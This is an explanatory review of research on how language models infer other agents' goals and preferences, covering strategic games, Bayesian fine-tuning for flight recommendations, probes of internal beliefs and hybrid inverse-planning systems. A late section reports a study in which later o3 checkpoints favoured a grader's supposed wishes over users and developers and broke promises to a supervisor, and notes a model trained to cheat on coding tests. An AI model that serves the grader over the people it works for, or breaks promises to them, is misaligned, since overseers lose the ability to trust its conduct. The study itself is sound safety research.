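When forecasting from history alone, the copy that practiced without the specification had about a third less error than the other copy. Its forecasts were better for the two more sophisticated opponents but worse for the simplest one. For the most sophisticated opponent, its improvement over a constant guess could have been due to chance.

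In Bayesian terms, removing the specification adds a hidden variable. The opponents in this training had three types with the same settings, so an ideal observer would calculate a forecast for each type and average the three, weighted by how well each type explained the history. The researchers didn't calculate that average, so we don't know how much of the remaining error of 0.034 comes from poor inference and how much from histories too short to identify the opponent.

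Another result shows that a model can be consistent without being accurate. After a version of reinforcement learning that rewarded good probabilities, Qwen's forecast, stated prediction, best response and final move agreed with one another more than 99% of the time, but the forecast had a larger error than a constant guess (0.117 against 0.078). GPT-4o, by contrast, failed because its predictions and explanations didn't fit together.

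### Is it easier to use a belief than to form one?

The hide-and-seek results suggest that models can use a posterior more easily than they can form one, but the two tasks weren't equally hard. A hider that expects the seeker to look on the left will probably hide on the right, so a seeker that knows what the hider expects should look on the right. That takes one step, and a simple rule about direction would be enough. To infer the same belief from the history, GPT-5.4 had to work out how an unfamiliar program had been learning from its opponent's moves.

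Another kind of game produced the opposite result. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, by Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, had open models play against an opponent who chose between two actions with fixed but hidden probabilities. The researchers used a probe to read the model's estimate of those probabilities from its activations, then calculated which action would earn the most if that estimate were right. In about 95% of games, that action would have earned more than the model's actual play. Llama 3.1 70B closed only 34% of the gap between random play and the best possible play, but acting on its internal estimate would have closed nearly all of the rest.

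The difference probably comes from which step was difficult. Against a fixed opponent, the estimate is close to a count of past moves. Choosing an action takes more work because the payoffs change from game to game. Suppose action A earns 4 points if the opponent plays A and 9 if the opponent plays B, while action B earns 7 and 5. If the opponent plays A 60% of the time, B is slightly better, with an expected payoff of 6.2 compared with 6.0 for A. In hide-and-seek, the forecast is the hard part, and the best response is obvious once the player has one. Neither experiment supports the claim that using a belief is generally easier or harder than forming one.

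Some of the failures to act on beliefs also came from a simple bias towards a label. Llama tended to choose the action labelled "A" whatever the payoffs were, and it still favoured "A" when the researchers changed the order. Stating the belief in the prompt reduced this bias but didn't consistently raise the payoff. GPT-5.4 mini did much better in two-action games, where acting on its own stated beliefs would have improved its expected payoff in only 8.5% of games. The figure was 28.1% when the opponent or player had three actions.

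One condition in the same study tested something closer to inferring an intention. The prompt gave two payoff tables, each representing what the opponent might want. The model had to work out how an opponent with each table would play and compare that with the opponent's actual moves, which is a small version of inverse planning. The open models did much worse here than when the prompt stated how each type of opponent behaved, and some performed close to chance. In a related test, though, Llama still chose the best response 94% of the time. The researchers suggest that it may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves without identifying the type. If so, a high payoff would not be evidence that the model had inferred what the opponent wanted.

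### Short histories, prompts and effort

In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das and Dube (2026) studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They interrupted its written reasoning after each sentence and measured the probabilities it assigned to different types of opponent and to its own next move. The opponent probabilities generally settled before the move probabilities, and changes in the opponent probabilities predicted changes in the move probabilities better than the reverse.

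The model often mistook tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the opponent's last move, for one that always defects. But it saw only the last ten rounds. If both players defected in all ten, the record has a probability of 1 under either strategy, so it doesn't change the prior odds between them. A single cooperative move by the opponent would distinguish the two, because tit-for-tat would cooperate in the next round, but an opponent who keeps defecting never gets that evidence.

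In nearly 95% of the rounds where the model ended up wrong about tit-for-tat, it had favoured the right answer earlier in its reasoning. Das and Dube regard this as abandoning a correct belief too hastily. The criticism is fair when the record of play favours tit-for-tat, but less so when the record fits another strategy equally well. The model could also sometimes choose well without identifying the strategy correctly. Against an opponent who chose at random, it identified the strategy only 26% of the time but gave the best move an average probability of 0.87, because it tended to defect when unsure and defecting was the best reply.

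Short histories don't fully explain GPT-5.4's errors in hide-and-seek. The researchers trained a separate predictor on other matches and tested it on the same histories. Its forecasts had a squared error of 0.019, compared with 0.059 for GPT-5.4, so the histories contained much information that GPT-5.4 didn't use. But the predictor had already learned what these opponents were like. A newcomer to the game with a broad prior would need more rounds to reach the same forecasts, even if it updated perfectly, so part of the gap could be a difference in priors.

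The format of the prompt also changes the results. When Qwen had trained only on prompts with a specification, some of its error on prompts without one may have come from their unfamiliar length and layout rather than the missing information. In live games, asking GPT-5.4 to state the opponent's strategy and likely next move before choosing raised its score per 50 rounds by 9 points as hider and 1.7 as seeker, though the gain as seeker could be chance. The same kind of prompt lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score by about 27 points as seeker and 32 as hider against an opponent that repeats winning moves and changes losing ones, although differences between the older runs make that comparison less reliable. Asking GPT-5.4 to report the opponent's belief before forecasting didn't clearly improve its forecasts.

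A low token limit can make a capable model look incapable. When GPT-5.4 had the update rules and the full history but could write only 8,192 tokens, it gave valid answers at 23 of 60 points. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, it answered at all 60, and 49 of its forecasts were within 0.001 of the truth. Running out of tokens doesn't explain its poor belief reports, because almost all of those calls returned valid answers on the first attempt and the failures were server errors. In live games, more reasoning effort didn't consistently help GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model. GPT-5.4 used medium effort in the tests on recorded matches, so higher effort might still make its belief reports better than a constant guess.

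## Inferring a user's preferences from choices

A travel assistant has to infer what its customer wants from what the customer picks, whereas players in hide-and-seek know each other's goals from the rules. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) turned this problem into a test with an exact Bayesian answer and asked whether a language model gets better at it by imitating an ideal observer.

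In each of five rounds, a simulated user chooses between three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The language model recommends one and then learns which one the user preferred. Every user has a hidden weight for each feature, which can be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A negative weight on price means that the user likes cheap flights, and a positive one means the opposite. Leaving out the user who doesn't care about anything, there are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users. Each feature runs from 0 to 1, and the user takes the flight with the highest score:

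score = Σ (weight × feature)

These users never make mistakes, so the likelihood of a choice is 1 under any preference that would have produced it and 0 under the rest. The ideal observer, which the researchers call the Bayesian Assistant, starts with all 624 preferences equally likely and eliminates those that a choice contradicts. If 200 remain and 150 of them favour cheap flights, the probability that this user favours cheap flights is 0.75. The assistant then averages the weights over the remaining preferences and recommends the flight that scores best with that average.

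### One update by hand

Suppose only two preferences remain, and they are equally likely. A saver weights price at −1 and duration at −0.5, while a hurried traveller weights price at −0.5 and duration at −1. Neither cares about stops or departure time.

| Flight | Duration | Price | Saver's score | Hurried traveller's score | Score with average weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 h 3 min (0.9) | $190 (0.1) | −0.55 | −0.95 | −0.75 |
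| 2 | 2 h 27 min (0.1) | $910 (0.9) | −0.95 | −0.55 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 8 h 18 min (0.4) | $460 (0.4) | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 |

The saver would take flight 1 and the hurried traveller flight 2. The assistant recommends flight 3, which neither would choose. This is a sensible compromise, because for each traveller flight 3 is only 0.05 worse than their favourite, while the other traveller's favourite is 0.40 worse. But Qiu and colleagues count it as an error, because they score only matches with the user's own choice. Always recommending the flight that the user is most likely to choose would do at least as well on that measure, so the assistant's accuracy is not quite the upper limit they take it to be.

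If the user now takes flight 2, the posterior probability that they are a hurried traveller is (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1. An observer who allowed for mistakes, with β = 4, would expect a hurried traveller to take flight 2 with probability 0.49 and a saver to take it with probability 0.10, so the posterior would be only 0.83.

### How models and people did

After each round, the researchers tested each model on 100 new sets of three flights, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. The Bayesian Assistant was right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, stayed at 37%. GPT-4.1 Mini went from 40% to 42% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 45% to 51%. Llama 3 70B improved the most of the language models, from 45% to 58%. These language models are now old, and none had the built-in reasoning that helped later models so much in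 ProteinWorld.

Follow-up tests suggest that Gemma had trouble both inferring the user's preferences and using them to make recommendations. Thirty rounds of evidence didn't help, and neither did a prompt to think step by step. Even when the prompt described the Bayesian Assistant's posterior in words, so that Gemma didn't have to infer the preferences itself, its recommendations were right only 38% of the time.

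People weren't much better. In a test where 720 participants played the assistant for 48 of the simulated users, the participants' accuracy rose from 39% to 47%. When they had little evidence, they tended to use a simple rule, such as recommending the cheapest flight. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes the same habit in language models without special training.

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three small models on 6,240 conversations, ten for each simulated user. One copy of each model learned to recommend what the user chose, and another learned to recommend what the Bayesian Assistant would have recommended at that point, even when that was wrong. The table gives the percentage accuracy after five rounds.

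| Model | Further training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 37 | 37 | 54 |
| | Users' true choices | 61 | 53 | 61 |
| | Bayesian Assistant's guesses | 76 | 66 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 38 | 41 | 59 |
| | Users' true choices | 62 | 56 | 63 |
| | Bayesian Assistant's guesses | 75 | 65 | 70 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 37 | 36 | 43 |
| | Users' true choices | 53 | 48 | 66 |
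| | Bayesian Assistant's guesses | 68 | 59 | 69 |

None of these copies had seen hotels or shopping in this training. The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, with four features and hidden weights. The shopping task is a harder test because it uses real products with written descriptions, and a user might want a shirt that is machine washable and comes in size XL. An exact Bayesian assistant for that task would be hard to write. Copies trained directly on shopping did better than these, at 81% to 84%. The transfer is impressive, but in all three tasks a user repeatedly picks from a short list and tells the assistant the answer, so the results don't show that the models would infer a preference from a complaint or a passing remark.

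The researchers also tried the flight task with 500 real people, who stated their preferences and then chose flights. The models without further training did surprisingly well. Gemma was right about 60% of the time, but it didn't improve from round to round. Most people want cheap flights, so a model can do well with a good prior and no updating. The further-trained copies did improve over the rounds, and those that had imitated the Bayesian Assistant did better than those trained on true choices. They also did better than the Bayesian Assistant itself, which doesn't allow for users who choose inconsistently.

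### Why imitate an assistant that is sometimes wrong?

Surprisingly, a model learns more from a teacher's guesses, about 40% of which are wrong, than from the right answers. This benefit depends on which mistakes the teacher makes. Qiu and colleagues tested whether errors help simply by stopping a model from memorizing its training data. They trained Gemma on true choices but replaced 40% of them with random wrong answers, and its accuracy after five rounds was only 45%.

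Learning a correct prior from the Bayesian Assistant does not seem to fully explain Gemma's performance. The Bayesian Assistant's prior was correct because it assumed that all 624 users were equally common, as they were in the experiment. But Gemma still reached 71% when its teacher started from Gemma's own lopsided prior, and 66% when the teacher started from the opposite of that prior.

A better explanation is that the Bayesian Assistant's guess depends only on information the model being trained also has, while the user's true choice depends on a preference hidden from that model. In the example with two travellers, half of the users with that history take flight 1 and half take flight 2. Training on true choices therefore gives the model contradictory answers to the same question, while the Bayesian Assistant always gives the same answer.

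By the log-loss argument, training on true choices should still lead to the posterior predictive, given enough data to average out the contradictory answers. With only 6,240 conversations, few histories repeat. But a shortage of data may not be the whole explanation, because Qiu and colleagues report that training on more examples brought no significant improvement. Perhaps they didn't add enough, or perhaps a model trained on true choices learns a cruder method early and the remaining error is too small to change it.

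### Inside the trained models

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis et al., October 2026) examines how the same models reach their recommendations. It sets four requirements: a model should act like the Bayesian Assistant, represent its beliefs, use those beliefs, and compute choices from them as the assistant does. The figures here are for Gemma. "Bayes-trained" means the copy that learned to imitate the assistant, and "choice-trained" means the copy that learned from users' true choices.

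| Requirement | Measure | Bayes-trained | Choice-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting | Agreement with the Bayesian Assistant | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Representing | KL divergence of the decoded prior for the last round (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Using | Correct response to an altered belief (0.5 for a model that never changes its answer) | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Computing | Agreement gained by putting the decoded beliefs into the assistant's own formula | 0.02 | 0.09 |

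The Bayes-trained copy has higher agreement scores because its training rewarded exactly this agreement, so its errors are more informative. When it disagreed with the assistant, it gave the assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and the last choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the choice-trained copy. The Bayes-trained copy saw only the assistant's top recommendation in training, so it must have learned the ranking of the other two flights indirectly. Its uncertainty also correlated more strongly with the assistant's (0.61, compared with 0.30 for the choice-trained copy). The order of the earlier rounds, which is irrelevant here, affected neither copy.

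The researchers trained probes to read the assistant's beliefs, meaning its probabilities for each hidden weight, from Gemma's activations. In both trained copies, the beliefs became readable in layers 15 to 25 of the network's 42. In the original Gemma, the probes did no better than assuming every weight was equally likely. So the further training produced these beliefs, and nothing suggests that Gemma tracked users' preferences before it.

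The researchers then altered the beliefs. They took the 500 conversations in which the assistant assigned the highest probability to the user liking, say, short flights, averaged Gemma's activations across them, and mixed this average into the activations from other conversations. Such a change in belief alters the assistant's recommendation in about a third of cases. The score in the table is higher when a model changes its answer in those cases and keeps it in the others. The Bayes-trained copy mostly did this, while random changes of the same size to the activations had almost no effect.

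The researchers spread this alteration over eight layers and 33 positions in the text. Changing a single position in a single layer had no effect, and wider changes generally worked better, so the belief doesn't seem to be stored in any one place. The alteration stopped working in the upper layers, although the probes could still read the belief there, so those layers contain information that the network no longer uses.

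The comparison slightly favors the Bayes-trained copy, because the researchers tuned the layers, positions and strength of the alteration on that copy. The choice-trained copy's score of 0.52 therefore may not mean that it completely fails to use its beliefs. When the researchers put the Bayes-trained copy's beliefs into the choice-trained one, its score rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Putting the choice-trained copy's beliefs into the Bayes-trained one lowered its score from 0.77 to 0.61. Better beliefs improve the score, but the two copies also differ in how they use them.

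For the last requirement, the researchers applied the Bayesian Assistant's formula to the beliefs the probes had read and used the result to choose the flight. For the Bayes-trained copy, this raised agreement only from 0.84 to 0.86, so the network was already making nearly full use of those beliefs. For the choice-trained copy, agreement rose from 0.69 to 0.78, so it evidently encoded more about the user than it used in its recommendations.

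Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that both copies act Bayesian and represent Bayesian beliefs. Only the Bayes-trained copy meets the requirements on using and computing, and it meets them only partly. Altering its beliefs didn't always change its answer when it should have, and the test of computing compares results from outside the network, so it doesn't show how the network gets from beliefs to a choice. Individual conversations with more accurate decoded beliefs also did not have choice probabilities closer to the assistant's, which counts against a simple link between beliefs and choices.

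The team also tested whether the network updates its belief after every round or combines all the evidence at the end. They blocked the flow of information between parts of the conversation so that only one of these routes remained. Agreement fell to 0.56 with only round-by-round updating and to 0.68 with only combining at the end. The network seems to rely more on combining the evidence at the end, which is mathematically just as good, but it normally uses more than either route allows.

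The results on using beliefs are much weaker for the other models. Altering beliefs had a smaller effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen. The assistant's formula also improved both copies of Qwen by about the same amount, 0.07 for the Bayes-trained one and 0.06 for the other. This fits an earlier finding by Qiu and colleagues, who asked the models to rate the user's preferences from 1 to 5 and worked out recommendations from the ratings. For the Bayes-trained Gemma, these were right 72% of the time, close to its direct recommendations. The Bayes-trained Qwen had learned to choose well for users but could not rate their preferences accurately. Its direct recommendations were right 68% of the time, while those worked out from its ratings were right only 36% of the time.

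This is stronger evidence that Gemma has an internal posterior over goals than anything from the theory-of-mind tests, because the researchers could compare Gemma's beliefs with the exact posterior and change those beliefs. But they only pushed one preference to an extreme and checked which flight Gemma chose, so the results don't show whether a shift from 0.6 to 0.7 would have the right small effect.

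### Reading a standard from examples

If someone edits every email to be shorter and less formal, their preference is easier to describe in words than as a set of weights. In *PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o writes down a guess at what the user wants, does the task accordingly, and compares the result with the user's own version. It revises its description up to three times and later drops any preference that the user's other examples don't support. Like inverse planning, this method tests a supposed goal by the behaviour it would produce, but it doesn't use probabilities. On writing tasks, it did 41% better than an earlier method, although GPT-4o also played the users.

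Developers face the same problem when they train a language model on human preferences. They usually rely on a reward model, a network that scores answers in place of a human judge, and its standards are fixed once its training ends. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, built one that infers the standard from examples in its input. Each example contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. For a new pair of answers, the network outputs the parameters of a Beta distribution, which describes its belief about an unknown probability:

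Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ)

μ is the predicted probability that the first answer is preferred, and τ measures how much evidence supports that prediction. With μ = 0.8 and τ = 5, the unknown probability has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.16. Raising τ to 50 leaves the mean unchanged but reduces the standard deviation to 0.06. Training penalises the network for moving away from a uniform prior, and the penalty shrinks as the number of examples grows. This is amortised inference in which the hidden variable is the shared standard behind the examples.

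On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, the network's accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64. The examples helped, but mostly by bringing the network up to the level of an ordinary reward model with fixed standards, which scored 70.2%. The more convincing test reversed the labels, so that the examples favoured harmful or dishonest answers. The network increasingly followed the reversed standard as the examples accumulated, with an accuracy of up to 89%, a result that a prior learned in training couldn't produce.

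Hong and colleagues also reversed only some of the examples. With 64 examples, the share of new judgments that followed the reversed standard differed from the share of reversed examples by about 8 percentage points on average, which they regard as good calibration. In a separate comparison with 32 examples, the gap was 10 points with the pull towards the uniform prior and 25 points without it, so the Bayesian part of the design seems to matter.

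Whether an ideal Bayesian observer would match the proportions in the examples depends on where the examples come from. If one person with one standard had made all 64 choices and got 30% of them wrong by accident, the observer would be almost certain of the standard by the end and would follow the majority nearly every time, not 70% of the time. Matching the proportions therefore shows that the network responds to the examples, but not that it draws the right conclusion from them.

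### Knowing a goal and serving it

A model that correctly infers what a person wants may still do something else. The flight experiments can't test for this, because their training rewarded recommendations that suited the user. Acting on a correct inference can also be harmful. Hong and colleagues' network inferred a harmful standard from examples and applied it, since inferring a standard doesn't determine whether it should be followed.

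*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied models that had reason to believe the grader would reward something different from what the user or developer wanted. The grader is the automated process that scores a model's output during reinforcement learning. The study used four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

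They instilled the beliefs by training copies of each version on synthetic documents, much as Kumar and colleagues did with users' motives. One copy learned that the grader rewards list comprehensions, Python's compact syntax for building lists, and that users prefer ordinary loops. Another copy learned the reverse. They then gave both copies programming tasks and measured how much more often each style appeared when the copy had been taught that the grader rewards it.

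The design depends on the opposing preference. In early trials, the documents described only one party's wishes, and the models often inferred that the other party wanted the same thing. That inference is reasonable when a preference is unstated, but it made whose wishes a model was following impossible to determine.

Later versions of o3 sided more with the grader, against both users and OpenAI's leadership. This increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. The results changed much less during training when the documents set users against the leadership instead.

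The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports figures from a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, then found it needed the tool to finish the job. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
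|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the other when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. In some cases it recalled in its written reasoning what the leadership wanted and then rejected it, so ignorance doesn't explain those broken promises. In another example, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the model answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and a stray note in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones.

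The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and training on the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues checked whether later versions had absorbed the documents better, and found that this didn't explain the trend. They got a similar result with a different model, which Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained in a way that led it to cheat on programming tests. That model followed the grader's supposed preferences far more than the original model did.

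During ordinary training, the grader mostly rewards what users want, so a model that serves users and a model that serves the grader behave alike. Because every action is equally likely under both goals, anyone trying to infer the model's goal from that behaviour has no reason to update their prior.

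## Language models inside explicit Bayesian programs

Fine-tuning made Gemma update more like the Bayesian Assistant. A developer can also leave the language model unchanged and have an ordinary program do the updating. The model generates possible goals for a person and estimates how likely each of the person's actions would be under each goal. The program multiplies these likelihoods into the probability of each goal and stores the posterior between actions.

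Traditional inverse-planning programs need someone to write down the possible goals and actions in advance, so researchers have mostly used them in mazes and similar small worlds. A language model can suggest goals for almost any scene, but it often combines the evidence badly. The hybrid therefore uses the language model to suggest goals and the Bayesian program to combine the evidence.

### The algorithm on a short scene

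1. Ask the language model for a short list of goals the person might have, with a prior probability for each.
2. When the person acts, ask the model how likely that action would be if the person had the first goal, then the second, and so on.
3. Multiply each goal's current probability by the likelihood the model gave.
4. Divide the results by their sum, so that they add up to one.
5. Keep this posterior as the prior for the next action, and return to step 2.
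6. To forecast, ask the model how likely each possible next action is under each goal, and average the answers using the posterior as weights.

Suppose a woman walks into an office kitchen that has a kettle and a coffee machine. The language model generates three possible goals for her: tea, coffee or instant noodles. She fills the kettle and then takes a bowl from the cupboard.

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of filling the kettle | Posterior | Likelihood of taking a bowl | Posterior |
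|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Coffee | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Noodles | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.5 | 0.70 |

Filling the kettle favours tea, but people rarely drink from bowls, so noodles are the most probable goal, at 0.70. If the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to her looking for a fork next if she wants noodles and 0.1 if she wants a drink, the forecast is 0.70 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.38. The code does the arithmetic correctly, so the quality of the answer depends on the list of goals, the priors and the six likelihoods, all of which came from the language model.

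### Four ways to divide the work

LAIP, the system in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025), follows these steps closely. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also lets the language model choose which mental variables to include, such as beliefs or goals. In LIRAS, the system in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), the language model writes a small simulation of the situation, and a planner computes the likelihoods. ROTE, the system in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, uses short Python programs as its hypotheses.

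| System | What a hypothesis is | Source of the likelihood | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAIP | A preference in words | The language model's judgement | One call per hypothesis for each action, with 20 hypotheses in the main tests |
| AutoToM | A possible belief, goal or observation | The language model's judgement | About 30 calls and 11,300 tokens per question |
| LIRAS | Goals, beliefs, rewards or costs in a simulation | A planner, using the softmax | Writing code for each scene, with retries until it runs |
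| ROTE | A program that outputs an action | Whether the program's output matches the action | A slow first prediction, then very cheap ones |

LAIP's first test used a building with three restaurants. A simulated diner starts where only the open Chinese restaurant is visible and walks until it can see that the Japanese one is closed. It then goes back for Chinese food, although the Mexican restaurant is also open. The natural conclusion is that the diner likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. LAIP assigned this ranking a probability of 48.4%. GPT-4o, the language model inside LAIP, assigned it 1.2% when asked directly, less than the 5% it would have if all 20 hypotheses were equally likely. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised the figure to 11.9%.

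Gelpí and colleagues also tested whether code has to do the multiplication. Mixtral and Gemma 2, two less capable models, did significantly better when code calculated the posterior, but this made no difference for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's improvement therefore came almost entirely from having to consider each goal separately, rather than from having code do the arithmetic.

On 300 questions about what someone in a flat is looking for, LAIP with GPT-4 was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for people. More than half of LAIP's gain over GPT-4 alone came from one of the four types of question, in which the person's beliefs had just changed. LAIP got 80.4% of those right and GPT-4 alone got 2.7%. Guessing between the two possible answers would get about half right, so GPT-4 must have been following a rule that favoured the wrong answer.

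In a more open-ended test, a woman called Alice chose food four times, but illness or a lack of options determined three of the choices. GPT-4o alone assigned a 62% probability to her liking plain or comfort food and 5% to her true tastes, Thai and Indian. LAIP assigned 37% to her true tastes. If everyone who is ill would eat plain food, then eating it while ill is only weak evidence of a person's tastes, and LAIP's likelihoods account for this automatically.

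### Choosing what to model

AutoToM starts with the fewest mental variables that might answer the question and uses only the most recent action. If the answer is too uncertain, it adds variables or earlier actions. It penalizes each version by the entropy of its answer, a measure of uncertainty, plus 0.02 for every mental variable. In one story, a florist, Kavya, sees fresh roses, and a monkey then damages them without her noticing. A model that left out her actions gave a probability of 0.50 that she still thought the roses were fresh. Adding her goal and the fact that she had begun arranging the roses raised the probability to 0.97.

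Across five theory-of-mind tests, AutoToM averaged 80.9%, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o, the language model it uses. On the goal questions about the flat, it scored 62.3%, compared with 32.3% for GPT-4o. But the rule for choosing a model favors confident answers, which may be wrong. The confidence threshold for stopping is also fairly low. With three mental variables and two possible answers, AutoToM can stop once one answer reaches a probability of about 67%.

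LIRAS relies on the language model's judgement less than the other two do. Gemini 2.0 Flash reads the instructions and pictures and writes code for the environment and for what the person might want or believe. LIRAS then computes the likelihoods by planning. The table gives the correlations between LIRAS's answers and people's judgements in the food-truck experiment by Baker and colleagues and in one about an astronaut crossing difficult terrain to collect packages.

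| What people judged | Gemini alone | Gemini with the generated code, no inference program | OpenAI's o3 alone | LIRAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student's beliefs | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| The student's desires | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| The astronaut's rewards | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| The astronaut's costs | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

In the second column of figures, Gemini was given the simulation it had already produced from the pictures. That simulation was accurate enough for LIRAS to succeed, but Gemini did no better with it than without it, so its difficulty was with the inference and not just with reading the pictures. LIRAS works only in grid-like worlds, and the instructions must list the available actions. Baker and colleagues' hand-built model also had a higher correlation on desires, at 0.91, so writing the model automatically seems to lose some accuracy.

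### Programs in place of goals

ROTE is for behaviour that follows a routine, such as patrolling a room clockwise. Each candidate program predicts one action at every step. If the person takes that action, the program's likelihood for that step is 1 − ε, where ε is a small allowance for noise, and the other actions share ε equally. With six possible actions and an ε of 0.1, a correct prediction has a likelihood of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.02, so a single wrong prediction lowers a program's probability by a factor of 45 relative to a program that predicted correctly.

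In tests in a grid world and a household simulator, ROTE was up to 50% more accurate than rival methods. It significantly outperformed direct prompting, even though the prompted baseline used whichever of three language models did best. It also predicted people's next moves in the grid world about as well as other people did. People were much better at predicting some goal-directed behaviour, such as moving every pink block to a corner.

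Once ROTE has written its programs, it can rerun them without calling the language model, even in a new grid. But a program for patrolling clockwise is a policy in the sense used for ToMnet's agents, and ROTE doesn't infer why an agent would patrol. Its success suggests that forecasting someone's behaviour often doesn't require inferring their intention.

### A robot with a partner

In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) used the method for live cooperation. A person and a robot arm built a structure together from coloured blocks, but each saw only a picture of how it should look from their own side. The robot began with four equally likely candidates for the person's picture. For each candidate, GPT-5.4 nano predicted what the person would do, and its judgement of how well the prediction fitted their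 actual moves served as the likelihood.

In a pilot with five people, teams finished in an average of 5.2 steps with the goal inference and 6.4 without it. Trust in the robot averaged 84.9 with it and 81.1 without. These differences are small for five participants, and the robot updated its belief only twice per task, though the average probability it assigned to the true picture rose both times. The system then passed the posterior back to a language model to plan the robot's next move, so the design doesn't guarantee that the plan used it properly.

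### Choosing what to ask

A program that stores a posterior can also work out which question would reduce its uncertainty the most. Lindley proposed the usual measure, expected information gain, in 1956, as *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) recounts. For a given question, it is:

H(answer) − Σ P(goal) × H(answer | goal)

H is entropy, measured in bits. The first term is how uncertain the answer is now, and the second is how uncertain it would be, on average, if the program knew the goal. After the woman in the kitchen has taken a bowl, "Are you making something to eat?" has an expected gain of 0.88 bits. "Did you sleep well?" has a gain of zero, even if its answer is completely unpredictable, because knowing whether she is making tea or noodles wouldn't make the answer any easier to predict. Both terms would then be one bit.

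Most people would ask her what she was making, and her answer would remove all 1.12 bits of remaining uncertainty. The systems tested so far ask only yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions because the formula needs a probability for every possible answer.

In *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023) used GPT-4 to find which of ten products a simulated shopper wanted. GPT-4 generated eight yes-or-no questions at a time, and a program selected the one that would leave the least uncertainty. In 150 tasks, this method did better after three questions than GPT-4 alone did after four. The program treated each answer as either consistent or inconsistent with a product, so one wrong judgement could permanently rule out the right product.

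Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) allow uncertain answers and use the full formula in *BED-LLM*. They tested the system on 20 Questions without giving it a list of possible answers. With GPT-4o, it identified 93% of animals, compared with 45% for GPT-4o alone and 62% for GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning. Across six language models and three categories, the average gain over prompting alone was 37 percentage points. The system also improved film recommendations for simulated users, though by less.

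BED-LLM prompts the language model for possible animals given the conversation so far, then checks each animal against every earlier answer and discards those that don't fit. When Choudhury and colleagues removed this check and relied on the model's in-context beliefs, the success rate on animals fell from 93% to 25%. GPT-4o often proposed animals that earlier answers had already ruled out. It was much better at judging whether a given animal fitted an answer than at producing animals that fitted all the answers.

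This helps explain why the hybrids work. They mostly ask the model to reason from a hypothesis to the evidence, which is easier for it than the reverse. In another version of BED-LLM, the model stated its uncertainty about the animal after each imagined answer, and it succeeded only 70% of the time.

### When the list or the likelihoods are wrong

Suppose the woman in the kitchen wants porridge. It isn't on the list, so its probability stays at zero. When she reaches for the oats, the language model gives this a likelihood of 0.01 under each of the three goals. Equal likelihoods cancel, so the posterior for noodles stays at 0.70. But the sum in step 4 is only 0.01, which is a warning that her action was unlikely under every goal on the list. A well-designed program would respond to such a small sum by requesting new goals.

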